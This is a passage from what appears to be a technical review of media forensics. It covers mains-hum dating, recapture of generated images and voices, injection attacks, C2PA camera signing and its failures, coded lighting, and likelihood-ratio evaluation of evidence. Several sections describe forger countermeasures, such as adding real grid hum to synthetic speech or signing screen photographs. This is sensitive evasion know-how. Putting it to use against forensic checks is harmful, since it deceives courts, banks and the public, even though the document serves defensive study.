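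To give the recording a false date, the forger also has to add a new trace. Chuang and colleagues tried adding artificial traces and real ones from another time. When they moved the whole band around 60 Hz from one recording to another, the trace extracted from the result almost matched the source's.

They then used a likelihood ratio to work out where evidence of such a forgery could lie. Let *I* be the sound inside the altered band and *O* the sound outside it. The ratio is

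P(*I*, *O* | forged) / P(*I*, *O* | genuine) = P(*I* | *O*, forged) / P(*I* | *O*, genuine)

The probability of *O* cancels because the forgery doesn't change the sound outside the band. An examiner can therefore detect the forgery only from how well the band fits the rest of the recording. Unlike in a genuine recording, the two are independent in this kind of forgery.

Harmonics provide one such relation, because they should all drift together. In a genuine recording, the traces at 60 and 180 Hz had a correlation of 0.66. When the two traces came from different recordings, the correlation averaged 0.02. If a forger changes only the 60 Hz trace, the harmonics may reveal when the recording was really made.

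The band around the mains frequency also contains some of the ordinary recorded sound, so it should get louder and quieter along with the neighbouring frequencies. A band transplanted from another recording follows that recording's loudness instead, which can produce visible edges in a spectrogram (a picture of how the sound's frequencies change over time). This check is hard to automate because the examiner doesn't know which bands to inspect and would have to scan the whole spectrum finely.

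An examiner who can make or obtain another recording under similar conditions can also compare the band's statistics. Chuang and colleagues made two recordings four days apart with the same loudspeaker and microphone. In five-second segments of each, they measured the band's variance and its kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur. The genuine values were similar on both days and clearly different from the forged ones.

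### How the forger can respond

A forger who expects these checks can change several harmonics consistently and adjust the new band's loudness to follow the original band's. The adjustment hides the edges in the spectrogram but also damages the planted trace. Across 13 recordings, the correlation between the forger's intended trace and the one an examiner would extract fell from nearly 1 to about 0.6.

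The damaged forgery's correlation is probably too low to mislead an examiner who searches for an unknown date. In the noise-free data of Hua and colleagues, a ten-minute trace had a correlation of at least 0.8 at about 1,000 positions in a single week, so many wrong times would fit better than the one the forger chose. If somebody claims a particular time, the examiner has to compare the correlation at that time with a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 would reject the damaged forgery, but it would also nearly reject the genuine video that Moysiadis and colleagues made under a weak bulb.

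Chuang (2012), in *Resiliency Assessment and Enhancement of Intrinsic Fingerprinting*, evaluated forgery against detection on 100 ten-minute segments. A further test checked the strength of the 60 Hz peak, which the loudness adjustment had made unusually uniform across recordings.

| What the forger changes | Harmonics check | Band statistics check | Peak strength check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace at 60 Hz | Nearly perfect | Not used | Not used |
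| The trace at several harmonics | No longer effective | Works | No better than guessing |
| Several harmonics and the band's loudness | No longer effective | No better than guessing | Works |

Each countermeasure the forger uses defeats one check and triggers another. Chuang modelled this contest as a game and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing only its own. With a total false-alarm rate of 10%, the examiner should rely entirely on the peak strength check, and the forger should adjust the loudness strongly but not completely. The examiner then detects fewer forgeries than if the forger had not responded, but still does much better than guessing. The harmonics check hardly matters at the equilibrium, because a competent forger will have defeated it.

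The journal version, *Anti-Forensics and Countermeasures of Electrical Network Frequency Analysis* (2013), also studies the best strategies for both the forger and the analyst. Chuang's segments all came from one set-up, a microphone recording internet audio from a loudspeaker, so the results don't show how the checks would perform with other rooms, recorders or grids. A false-alarm rate of 10% is also far too high for a court.

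### Hum under a generated voice

Chuang and colleagues altered genuine recordings and did not test synthetic speech, so whether their checks would work on it is a matter of inference. A forger who starts with a clean generated voice has no old trace to remove, so there should be no gap in the spectrum and no original hum left at the higher harmonics. If the generator produces its own hum, perhaps because its training recordings contained one, the forger would again have a trace to remove.

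The harmonics check would catch a forger who added a single artificial tone, but not one who laid real recorded hum under the voice. The harmonics in real hum agree with one another because they come from the same grid at the same moment. The hum also runs without a break, so a search for jumps in its phase would find nothing.

The loudness check is probably weaker too when a forger adds hum to a clean voice. The mismatch it detects arises when a forger replaces a band in a genuine recording and discards the ordinary sound in it. Adding hum discards nothing, and it resembles what happens in a real room, where hum and speech add together before they reach the microphone.

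Comparing a disputed recording with a reference recording would still help if somebody says which device made the disputed one and where. The examiner can record in the same room with the same device and compare the strength of each harmonic. Real hum from another place would probably have a different profile, although the profile also changes when people switch appliances on or move the recorder. An examiner could also check how the device processed the sound. For example, many recorders automatically raise the volume during pauses, which should make the hum louder too. This evidence concerns the whole recording, so it would count against a fake even if the mains trace matched the record perfectly.

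Wyton and Rehman's training method illustrates how little a mains trace can reveal by itself. They added artificial traces to 5,000 speech clips without hum to get enough examples, and labelled those with natural drift as genuine. The trained network classified 99% of the test examples correctly in audio and 88.3% in video. But it learned to reject only traces with particular faults, including the wrong nominal frequency and a splice between two traces, so it should accept an invented trace that has none of them.

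The system also helps a forger by counting a natural trace in either the sound or the picture as strong evidence that a recording is genuine. Wyton and Rehman chose this rule because many genuine recordings lack one of the two, but it lets a forger add hum to a generated video without also faking the flicker. Only a confident finding from the checks of the face, pulse and lip movements can then override the verdict. Requiring a match with the grid's record for the claimed time would exclude invented traces, but not real hum from that time.

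In *A lightweight deep learning model for rapid detection of fabricated ENF signals*, Pazylkarim, Nagothu and Chen (2024) trained a neural network to detect fabricated traces in audio. It looks for patterns of interference in the mains signal and is small enough to run on a cheap single-board computer. They report that it worked in their experiments, but like other learned detectors, it may fail on fabrications unlike those in its training data. Real hum under a synthetic voice is even harder to detect, because the hum itself isn't fabricated.

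### Comparing hum during a call

A forger has less time during a video call, and the reference comes from the other participants' recordings instead of a grid log. Nagothu and colleagues designed their DeFakePro system to allow for participants who send false traces to corrupt the reference. Its rule for choosing the reference tolerates a limited number of dishonest participants, and all the honest devices choose the same reference as long as the attacker controls no more than that number.

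On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, agreeing on a reference took 0.48 seconds for 50 participants and 48.5 seconds for 500, because the work grows with the square of the number of participants. The delay is short enough for an ordinary meeting. Each device must also collect enough sound or video to measure a trace, and the call software may have removed the hum.

Nagothu and colleagues note that a dishonest participant completely controls the sound and picture they send. But the team did not try to add the right hum to its test fakes, so its reported accuracy applies only to attackers who don't know about the check.

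An attacker who knows about the system could measure the current mains frequency and add it to a synthetic voice. An attacker in the group that chooses the reference would not even need to measure it, because the system sends each member the others' traces. Making participants commit to their own traces before seeing anyone else's would remove that source, but an attacker on the same grid could still get the frequency from a wall socket. An attacker on another continent would need only a partner or a small device on the right grid. The system can stop a replayed recording or a fake prepared before the call, since neither could contain the mains frequency at the time of the call.

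### What different forgers can achieve

A forger who doesn't know about the test will usually publish a voice without a matching trace, but the lack of one rarely proves anything. The test is much more informative if the file has a clear hum that doesn't match the claimed time, which could happen if the forger mixed the voice with background noise recorded on another day.

A forger who knows about the test but has no grid data can invent a natural-looking drift. The grid-frequency model in the 2022 physics-inspired study can generate one, and so can the simpler model that Wyton and Rehman used. An invented trace can pass a test that checks only whether the hum looks natural, but it would match the record at the claimed time only by luck. If the 1,000 positions that Hua and colleagues found were one second apart, about one position in 600 had a correlation of at least 0.8. Some of those were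 probably next to the true position, so an invented ten-minute trace may have a lower chance of reaching that correlation.

A forger with the grid's record or a live measurement can produce a match, so a match shows little more than that the hum fits the claimed time. It doesn't show that the voice is genuine. If the trace in a genuine recording has been replaced, the examiner can still use Chuang's checks, preferably with a reference recording from the same conditions. If a generated voice has real hum, better evidence probably lies in the room acoustics, the device's processing or the file's history. No published experiment has measured how often examiners would detect such a fake.

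A forger with a recorder on the right grid can play the voice aloud at the claimed time and capture real hum without altering the file. To claim an earlier date, the forger would have to replace the hum of the re-recording with an older trace, and the checks for a replaced trace would then apply.

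## Real devices that record synthetic content

In recapture, a real device records synthetic content. A forger with the right camera can photograph a screen that shows a generated scene, or a forger can play a cloned voice aloud and record it. The camera's sensor multiplies light from a screen by the same pattern as light from a real scene, so the picture matches the camera's reference fingerprint.

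Tests for forged traces find nothing in a recapture because its traces are real. The fingerprint wasn't built from stolen photographs, so the triangle test has no remnants of them to detect. An uncompressed recapture even contains the fragile part of the fingerprint that JPEG compression destroys. A microphone in a mains-powered room picks up real hum, whose frequency matches the grid record for the time of the re-recording.

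To link a fake scene to a particular person's camera, a forger needs that camera, but any recorder on the right grid will pick up the right mains hum.

### How recapture affects learned detectors

A learned detector could in principle recognise the generated content inside a recapture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested this with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. They converted each to a physical form and back in one of four ways: scanning a colour printout, or photographing a printout, a screen or a projection. They also sent the originals through two to six rounds of sharing on platforms such as WhatsApp and Facebook. Of 17 detectors, 16 caught fewer fakes after the conversion. The table shows the share of generated images that four of them caught:

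| Detector | Original files | After sharing | After printing, projection or display |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% |
| DNF | 90.6% | 91.0% | 0.05% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |

DIRE and DNF rely on traces of the diffusion process. These traces survived repeated compression but not being printed or shown on a screen and then recaptured, after which both detectors labelled nearly everything real. AIDE performed best, probably because it also uses image content, but it misclassified about a fifth of the genuine originals.

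Detectors lose less accuracy on filmed deepfakes. *Through the Lens* (2025) tested 15 detectors on deepfake videos that had been filmed from four screens with two phones. The detectors' accuracy fell by 10.7% on average and by 25.4% at worst.

For speech, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, played genuine and synthetic recordings through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. They then retrained it on speech that they had filtered with room impulse responses, which describe how a loudspeaker, room and microphone together change a sound. These are the shares of recordings that the detector classified correctly:

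| Speech | Original file | Re-recorded | Re-recorded, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
| VITS | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| XTTS v1.1 | 100% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
| XTTS v2 | 100% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| Genuine | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

Re-recording made the detector classify fake speech as genuine but hardly affected its results on genuine speech. Added noise changed the accuracy for each synthesis system by at most about 3 percentage points, so the fakes probably passed because playback removes the cues the detector relies on. Retraining lowered the equal error rate to 11%, but it used room responses from the same 109 set-ups as the test recordings, so the detector would probably do worse in other rooms.

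*ReplayFactor* (2026) reports that detectors trained on replayed synthetic speech still perform poorly on unfamiliar synthesis methods and playback equipment. Because earlier collections covered too few methods, devices and languages, the paper presents a new one of about 185,000 replayed synthetic utterances in Chinese from 90 pairs of devices.

### Marks of a screen

An examiner can also look for signs of the recapture itself. A screen and a sensor are both fine grids, and when a camera photographs a screen, the grids interfere and produce coarse, often coloured bands called moiré. The same aliasing, in time instead of space, makes a lamp's flicker look slower in video. Suppose each screen pixel covers 1.05 sensor pixels. The screen's grid then repeats 1/1.05 = 0.952 times per sensor pixel. At one sample per pixel, this is indistinguishable from a pattern that repeats 1 − 0.952 = 0.048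 times per pixel, so the picture shows a band every 21 pixels.

Many screens also flicker as they refresh or dim, and a rolling shutter turns the flicker into light and dark stripes. *Combined Flicker-banding and Moire Removal for Screen-Captured Images* (2026) presents a collection of pictures with both these stripes and moiré patterns, taken from three types of display. Recaptured pictures may also have soft edges, shifted colours and uneven lighting.

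*Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) describes a small neural network meant to stop people from photographing a private picture on a screen and forwarding it. The network detects these recaptures from moiré, soft edges and uneven lighting. Its accuracy was 98.89%, 4.67 percentage points higher than a standard network's. Its developers say it is weak on sharp recaptures from modern OLED screens and needs more varied training data, and they have not yet tested it against people who deliberately try to evade it.

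A lack of moiré does little to prove that an image isn't a recapture, because the pattern depends on the screen, the distance and the angle, and software can remove it. *Improving Complex Moiré Removal with Generative Supervision* (2026) reports that general-purpose image generators now remove moiré remarkably well, and uses them to make training data for specialised programs. But a generator redraws the pixels, so removing moiré this way would probably also remove the sensor fingerprint, as ordinary inpainting does.

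Moiré is also weak evidence of deception, because people photograph screens for many ordinary reasons and the picture on the screen may be a genuine photograph.

### Synthetic streams that bypass the sensor

In an injection attack, the forger feeds a synthetic stream into the device's software after the point where the sensor's data would enter. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two forms of this attack on remote face checks. In one, software that acts as a camera plays a prepared video. In the other, a real camera films the impostor, and software swaps the face before passing the video on.

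A prepared video lacks the fingerprint of the customer's phone, so the camera check that Mukherjee and Mohanty proposed for banks should reject it unless the forger has copied the fingerprint. A live face swap may still contain a sensor fingerprint in the background, but from the impostor's camera. Neither needs to be filmed from a screen, so checking for moiré or flicker finds nothing. A bank therefore needs separate checks for injection and recapture.

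*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes using the phone's motion sensors. A handheld phone moves slightly during a selfie, while a phone on a stand is unusually still and a simulated phone may produce no motion data. The researchers compared 15 methods of analysing this data but used simplified stand-ins for real attacks, which they note falls short of a full evaluation under CEN/TS 18099, the European specification for testing injection detection. An attacker who controls the phone's software might also be able to supply false motion data.

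### Signing a picture at capture

A camera can add a mark that depends on a secret instead of on physics. The most widely used system is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Its records are called Content Credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describe its main parts, which work together as follows:

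1. The camera calculates a hash, a short number that changes if the file's data change.
2. It writes a manifest, which contains the hash and statements about the picture's origin, edits and any use of AI.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that should never leave the device.
4. It attaches a certificate, which links the matching public key to the manufacturer, and may add a timestamp from a trusted service.
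5. A checking program later recalculates the hash, tests the signature with the public key and looks up the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones.

A forger can estimate a sensor's fingerprint from published photographs but cannot recover the private key from the signatures on them, so the forger has to break into the device or make it sign something false.

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023. In May 2026, Canon began offering its system for the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II to news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). Sony supports C2PA for photographs and video on several professional models, though only selected newsrooms can use its checking service, according to Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus*. Google's Pixel 10 phones also sign pictures under C2PA.

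Apple (2026) took a different approach with Reference Image, an opt-in mode on the iPhone 18 Pro's main camera. The sensor signs its data immediately after capture, before other software processes it, as TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) explains. Apple's servers then turn the signed data into a reference image, which the phone displays beside the ordinary photograph so that a viewer can check what the phone's heavy processing or a later edit has changed.

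Sam Gregory had campaigned for such camera modes for more than a decade with the human rights group WITNESS, partly because people kept dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), he welcomed Apple's version but listed open questions.

A missing C2PA signature, like a missing sensor fingerprint, is weak evidence about authenticity, because screenshots and most uploads remove the manifest. A valid signature shows who signed the manifest and that nobody has changed it since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a valid signature does not show that the manifest's statements are true.

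### Why Nikon revoked its certificates

Nikon (2025) added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on August 27, 2025. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign a false picture. According to Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service*, the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode could combine a new exposure with an image from another camera that did not sign its pictures. The Z6III signed the result as its own capture, and an online checking tool accepted it. Horshack later used the camera to sign an AI-generated image. The signing key had remained secret, but the camera's software did not check where the pixels came from.

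Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. It then told users it would revoke all the certificates it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Unlike a software fix, revocation invalidates the false pictures already in circulation, but it also withdraws support from genuine pictures signed with the same certificates.

Revoking a certificate works only if checking programs look for the revocation. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that C2PA makes this check optional to protect privacy. Nikon revoked the certificate of Horshack's camera in November 2025, but months later one approved program still reported the AI image's signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA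 Problems Alone* (2025) had already pointed out Nikon's dependence on other companies' software.

Golaszewski and colleagues also examined what a C2PA signature covers. The standard lets a device leave parts of a file unprotected, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location unprotected. The researchers changed the location in a signed picture, and a checking program displayed the false location without a warning. They could also replace a picture's trusted timestamp without being detected. A picture from an Arizona state trial passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it, because some certificates had expired. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence until the coalition corrects these problems.

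Phones are a further concern because their owners may be able to take control of the software. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, showed that a compromised Android phone can sign images its camera never took, even though Google's camera app has C2PA's highest security rating. Signing in separate hardware should be harder to subvert. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes encrypting the data between the sensor and a protected signing area, so that an injected stream would not get a signature. Apple moved signing into the sensor.

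### Depth as a defence against filmed screens

Even perfect signing hardware will sign a photograph of a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection as soon as Apple published its design. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025), which argues for signing inside devices, suggests adding depth data or a classifier that detects recaptured pictures.

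Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* reports whether the subject was three-dimensional, using a rough map that the camera's autofocus system provides of the distance to each part of the scene. In principle, the distances across a flat screen fit a plane, while those across a face or a room do not.

This should catch a simple recapture, but its reliability depends on the distances in the scene. How well autofocus can separate two objects depends on the difference between the inverses of their distances. For points 2 and 2.1 metres away, such as the front and side of a face, this is 1/2 − 1/2.1, or about 0.024 per metre. For hills 1 and 2 kilometres away, it is 0.0005 per metre, nearly 50 times smaller, so a genuine landscape may look as flat as a screen. A newsroom would need to know how often the system rejects genuine landscapes before treating a failed depth test as evidence of recapture.

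The depth data need the same protection as the picture, because a forger who can make a device sign false pixels may also be able to make it sign a false depth map.

### A secret code in the lighting

Camera signatures protect only pictures from cameras that add them, but the audience at a public speech may film it on phones that don't. In *Noise-Coded Illumination*, a Cornell-led team (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) instead makes each lamp's brightness fluctuate slightly according to a secret random code, so any camera in the room records the code without its owner's help.

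For a pixel that receives light from one coded lamp, they write

*y*(*t*) = (*l* + *c*(*t*)) *r* + noise

where *y* is the recorded brightness at time *t*, *l* is the lamp's average power and *c* is the code. The number *r* describes how much of the lamp's light reaches the pixel from that part of the scene. Someone who knows the code can estimate *r* from a series of frames:

*r* ≈ Σ*c*(*t*)*y*(*t*) / Σ*c*(*t*)²

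Suppose *l* is 200, *r* is 0.5, and the code over four frames is +2, −2, −2, +2. Without noise, the pixel records 101, 99, 99 and 101. The upper sum is 202 − 198 − 198 + 202 = 8 and the lower sum is 16, so the estimate is 8/16 = 0.5, the correct value of *r*. A pasted object with a constant brightness of 100 gives an estimate of 0.

Real frames contain noise, so the analysis needs many of them. If the noise and the code both have a typical size of 2 brightness levels, an estimate from 450 frames has an error of about 2 / (2 × √450), or 0.05. The team used 450 frames, or 15 seconds of video at 30 frames per second, in most of its experiments.

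Repeating the calculation for every pixel produces a code image, which shows the scene as it would look under the coded lamp alone. Inserted objects usually appear black in it. If several lamps have different codes, each produces its own code image with its own shadows. When the team added a stuffed animal to a video of a conference room, the animal reflected no coded light and cast no shadow in the code images.

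The code can also show when a video was recorded. As with a mains trace, the examiner slides the video's average brightness along the record of the code and looks for the best match. The code varies at 2 to 9 Hz, much faster than the grid's frequency drifts. That bandwidth gives about 14 independent values per second, or 350 in a 25-second clip. If the code behaves like random noise, chance correlations in a search through a whole year would reach only about 0.3, so a clear match would stand out.

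If the examiner matches short stretches separately, cuts appear as jumps in time and changes of speed as changes in slope. The test could therefore have exposed the slowed-down Pelosi video if coded lamps had lit the event. In a staged interview, the team replaced an answer with footage from an earlier sound check, and the analysis showed that the answer was recorded before the question.

### Tests and limits of coded light

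Michael and colleagues tried the method in nine real scenes. At a public event with more than 100 people, the audience did not notice the flicker. The team used an ordinary computer screen or an LED light costing less than $50 with a modified dimming circuit. The time match still worked under heavy compression, but code images deteriorated at lower compression. In sunlight, the match over the whole picture failed, but the team recovered it from shaded areas. Constant movement, overexposure and surfaces that the coded lamps do not reach also limit the method.

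A forger who knows the technique but not the code can try to estimate the code from the video, but in the team's tests such attempts tended to leave traces of the original scene or make the fake content inconsistent with the rest. Even a forger who has the code must invent a believable code image for each lamp, which is harder than inventing one picture. The main edits that can escape detection are those that change only the colour or brightness of a surface. Multiplying a pixel by a constant also multiplies its code signal, so the surface just appears to reflect more or less light. Recolouring a stain to look like blood would pass this test, as it passes the sensor fingerprint test.

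*Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* (Schwartz, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriLight, a system for verifying videos of live speeches. A small unit at the event measures the speaker's face and lip movements, compresses the measurements, protects them with a secret key and hides the result in invisible changes in the lighting. An examiner extracts this data from a published video and compares it with the face and lips shown. The system detected every fake from five deepfake models, with an AUC of at least 0.99. It does not protect the rest of the scene.

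*Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) describes LED lighting that switches between two mixtures of coloured light that look equally white to people. The switching embeds up to 128 bits in a 10-second clip, enough to identify a place and time.

Coded light should also help detect generated video that has been refilmed from a screen. A recording made outside the protected room contains no code. A screen filmed inside the room emits its own uncoded light, so it should appear mostly dark in the code image. Michael and colleagues did not report testing this.

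### What a forger has to obtain

| Mark | What a forger needs | Result when a real device films a generated scene |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fingerprint | The target's published photographs, or the camera | Matches the camera |
| Mains trace | The grid's record, or access to the grid | Matches the time of the re-recording |
| Camera signature | The private key, or a device that signs false data | Valid, unless a depth test detects the screen |
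| Coded light | The code and a convincing code image for each lamp | Probably no code in the generated scene |

A forger can copy the two natural traces using public data. A signature protects against outsiders but not against the owner of a signing camera, who can use it to film synthetic content on a screen. Coded light gives control to whoever runs the lights, who can help a forger by disclosing the code or lighting a staged scene. Michael and colleagues leave open who should hold the codes and how to present the results as evidence.

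In the McConnell affair, the suspects could have controlled both the phone and the room. A valid signature would have shown that the image was not a generated file posted directly, but it could still have been a photograph of a screen. A code in the room's lights would have helped only if someone outside the senator's office had installed the lamps and kept the code.

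## What a match or a missing trace is worth as evidence

A photograph of a screen can match the right camera, and a genuine photograph can fail to match after a few uploads. How much either result proves depends on how often it would occur under each explanation of the file. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(result | first explanation) / P(result | second explanation)

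By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

### The ratio for a camera match

Loison and colleagues got their best result on iPhones with iOS 26.1, where their new score had a true-positive rate of 93.8% and a false-positive rate of 5%. A match on this score therefore multiplies the odds that the candidate phone took the picture by 0.938 / 0.05, or about 19. The ordinary PCE had a true-positive rate of 11.2% on the same phones, so a match multiplies the odds by only about 2.

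If four phones are equally likely to have taken a picture, the odds for each are 1 to 3. A match with the new score raises the matching phone's odds to about 19 to 3, a probability of 86%. A match with the ordinary PCE raises the probability only from 25% to 43%. A failed match with the new score has a likelihood ratio of (1 − 0.938) / (1 − 0.05), or about 0.065, which cuts the odds to about a fifteenth of what they were. With the ordinary PCE the ratio is 0.93, so a failed match barely changes the odds.

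The ratio of 19 is uncertain because the 5% rate comes from about 12 false matches in 240 comparisons. The true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8.5%, which would put the ratio between 11 and 32. The error rates from the 2009 Flickr test give a ratio of about 40,000, but the ratio is far lower for phones with a shared software pattern.

All these ratios compare one device with other devices, not real pictures with generated ones. The figures of 19 and 2 are for phones of the same model and software. A ratio for real against generated pictures needs as its denominator the share of generated pictures that match the phone, which Loison and colleagues did not measure. That share can be very high. In Klier and Baier's full-size test, every ChatGPT picture matched all 22 phones, so a match was no evidence against ChatGPT having made the picture. A copied fingerprint or a screen photographed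 with the same phone also matches about as often as a genuine picture, so the ratio against those explanations is close to 1.

### The ratio for a detector's score

A learned detector's score is not a likelihood ratio, and a score of 0.9 does not mean the file is 90% likely to be fake. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) converts scores into log-likelihood ratios with the formula *as* + *b*, where *s* is the score and *a* and *b* are estimated from recordings of known origin.

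The formula is exact if the scores of genuine and fake recordings follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0 for genuine recordings and 2 for fakes. The logarithm of the ratio is then 2*s* − 2. A score of 3 gives 4, so it multiplies the odds of a fake by e⁴, or about 55.

Now suppose a new voice generator's fakes score only 0.5 on average. The correct formula becomes 0.5*s* − 0.125, and a score of 3 multiplies the odds by about 4. An examiner who kept the old formula would overstate the evidence almost fourteenfold. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) notes that researchers mostly report accuracy and rarely study how calibration changes on new generators, although platforms and newsrooms treat a detector's probability as a degree of trust.

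### One disputed file or a million uploads

In tests by Chandra and colleagues, the best commercial image detector caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. About 61% of the collection was fake, so the detector must have flagged roughly 1% of the genuine images. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that an image is fake by about 70.

In a single dispute where the other evidence leaves even odds, a flag from this detector raises the probability of a fake to nearly 99%. The same flag means much less when a platform screens everything:

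| Uploads | Generated | Generated images flagged | Genuine images flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 710 | About 10,000 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 71,000 | 9,000 | 89% |

Camera matching can also produce many false matches in a large search. At a 5% false-positive rate, looking for one suspect's iPhone among 100,000 pictures from other phones of the same model would produce about 5,000 false matches.

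A court doesn't know the base rate either, and an examiner who guessed it would be deciding part of the case. Under the approach in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection*, the examiner therefore reports the ratio, and the court sets the threshold for a decision from the prior odds and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### Four cases compared

| Case | References | Physical test | Learned detector |
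|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous clip on a social platform | Usually none, perhaps earlier posts by the same account | Rarely possible | Runs on a compressed copy |
| Photograph whose claimed photographer hands over the camera | New pictures from the camera, and other phones of the same model | Fingerprint match, for the whole picture and by region | Runs on the original file |
| Voice recording said to date from a given evening | The grid's log for that evening, if somebody kept one | Comparison of the hum with the log at the claimed time | Runs if the speech is clear enough |
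| Live video call | The other callers' hum, a wall socket, or a registered phone's fingerprint | Comparison of hum or fingerprint during the call | Runs during the call |

A flag on the anonymous clip is a reason to investigate, and its strength as evidence depends on the base rate of fakes. Once a clip has been shared, a clean result is almost no evidence that it is genuine. When Liang and colleagues simulated circulation, the specially trained multimodal models missed 98.6% of the fakes. Even if such a model passed every genuine clip, a clean result would multiply the odds that the clip is genuine by only 1 / 0.986, an increase of about 1.4%.

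An examiner could compare the clip's noise with the noise in the account's earlier posts, but a match might mean that the same generator made both. A missing trace isn't evidence either way, because nobody has claimed that a particular camera recorded the clip.

An examiner who has the camera can measure the error rates directly. They can take 100 new pictures in similar conditions, process them the way the disputed picture was processed, and count the matches. If 98 match, a failed match reduces the odds that this camera took the disputed picture about fiftyfold. The examiner can also run the learned detector on undisputed pictures from the same phone to see how often the phone's software causes false alarms.

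A match with the photographer's camera is good evidence that they did not borrow somebody else's picture, but weak evidence that they did not copy the camera's fingerprint onto another image or photograph a screen. A learned detector may still catch a generated image that was photographed from a screen, but less reliably than it would catch the original file.

The voice recording can be matched only if somebody logged the grid's frequency that evening. Zjalic writes in *The Future Of ENF Systems* that laboratories often refuse to share their logs because keeping them takes space, money and effort. He describes a cheaper logger, built around a Raspberry Pi, that uses about $3 of electricity a year. Its record had a correlation of 0.99 with a log from more than 100 miles away.

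In the Chinese grid data, a ten-minute trace had a correlation of at least 0.8 with about one in 600 positions in the record. If genuine recordings with a clear hum reach 0.8 nine times out of ten, a match multiplies the odds that the recording was made on the claimed evening, rather than at a random other time, by about 540. It multiplies the odds that the recording is genuine, rather than a forgery with the right hum added, by only about 1, because both would match about equally often.

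A missing hum is weak evidence. Wyton and Rehman could extract a usable trace from only 38% of the recordings in their test. Even if fakes never contained a trace, its absence would multiply the odds that a recording is genuine by 0.62. A clear hum that doesn't match the grid-frequency log for the claimed time is strong evidence against that time, but an honest witness may have the date wrong.

If noise suppression has removed the mains hum from a live call, the other participants can ask the caller to turn off the suppression and then test again, or they can ring back on a known number. Matching hum rules out a video prepared in advance but not a live fake. A bank that checks the camera fingerprint of a customer's registered phone gets stronger evidence, as long as it also tests for a copied fingerprint.

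Fraud is rare among logins, so even with a good test, most of the people stopped will be honest customers. If one login in 10,000 is fraudulent and the test rejects 1% of genuine customers, it stops about 100 of them for every impostor. That may be acceptable if the only consequence is a phone call.

### A matching voice can still be synthetic

Courts also hear voice comparisons, which test whether two recordings have the same speaker. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026), a practising forensic examiner compared 20 Czech recordings with genuine samples of the same four public figures. The examiner used the usual tools and knew that some of the recordings were synthetic.

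The four genuine recordings had likelihood ratios between 3.1 and 388 in favour of the same speaker. Complete fakes from YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, all had ratios below 1, and the examiner flagged every one as possibly synthetic. The four complete fakes from a 2024 version of ElevenLabs, a commercial service, had ratios of 32.7, 14.9, 4.6 and 0.002. The examiner did not flag the first two. One of those two had an average pitch of about 114 Hz, compared with 88 Hz in the genuine sample.

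A good voice clone should score well because the speaker ratio compares this speaker only with other speakers and leaves out the possibility that a machine is imitating this speaker. The camera ratio similarly leaves out the possibility of a copied fingerprint.

Two examiners also judged single sentences by ear. One recognised all 16 genuine sentences but only 4 of the 16 from the complete ElevenLabs fakes. The other caught all 16 fake sentences but also called 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic, so that examiner's verdict of "synthetic" multiplies the odds that a sentence is fake by only 1 / (11/16), or about 1.5. Both examiners marked nearly all their errors as low-certainty, and two people are too few to show how examiners in general would perform.

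### Experiments that compare or combine the tests

Few studies run physical and learned tests on the same files. Taniya AR, Bhavani P and Kaaparthi, in *A Comparative Analysis of Camera Optics and Latent Space Projections*, ran both on images from the Deepfake-Eval-2024 collection. Their physical test flags a face whose colour fringing does not fit the background. Lenses produce this fringing because they bend each colour by a slightly different amount. Their learned test measures how well the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 can reconstruct the picture.

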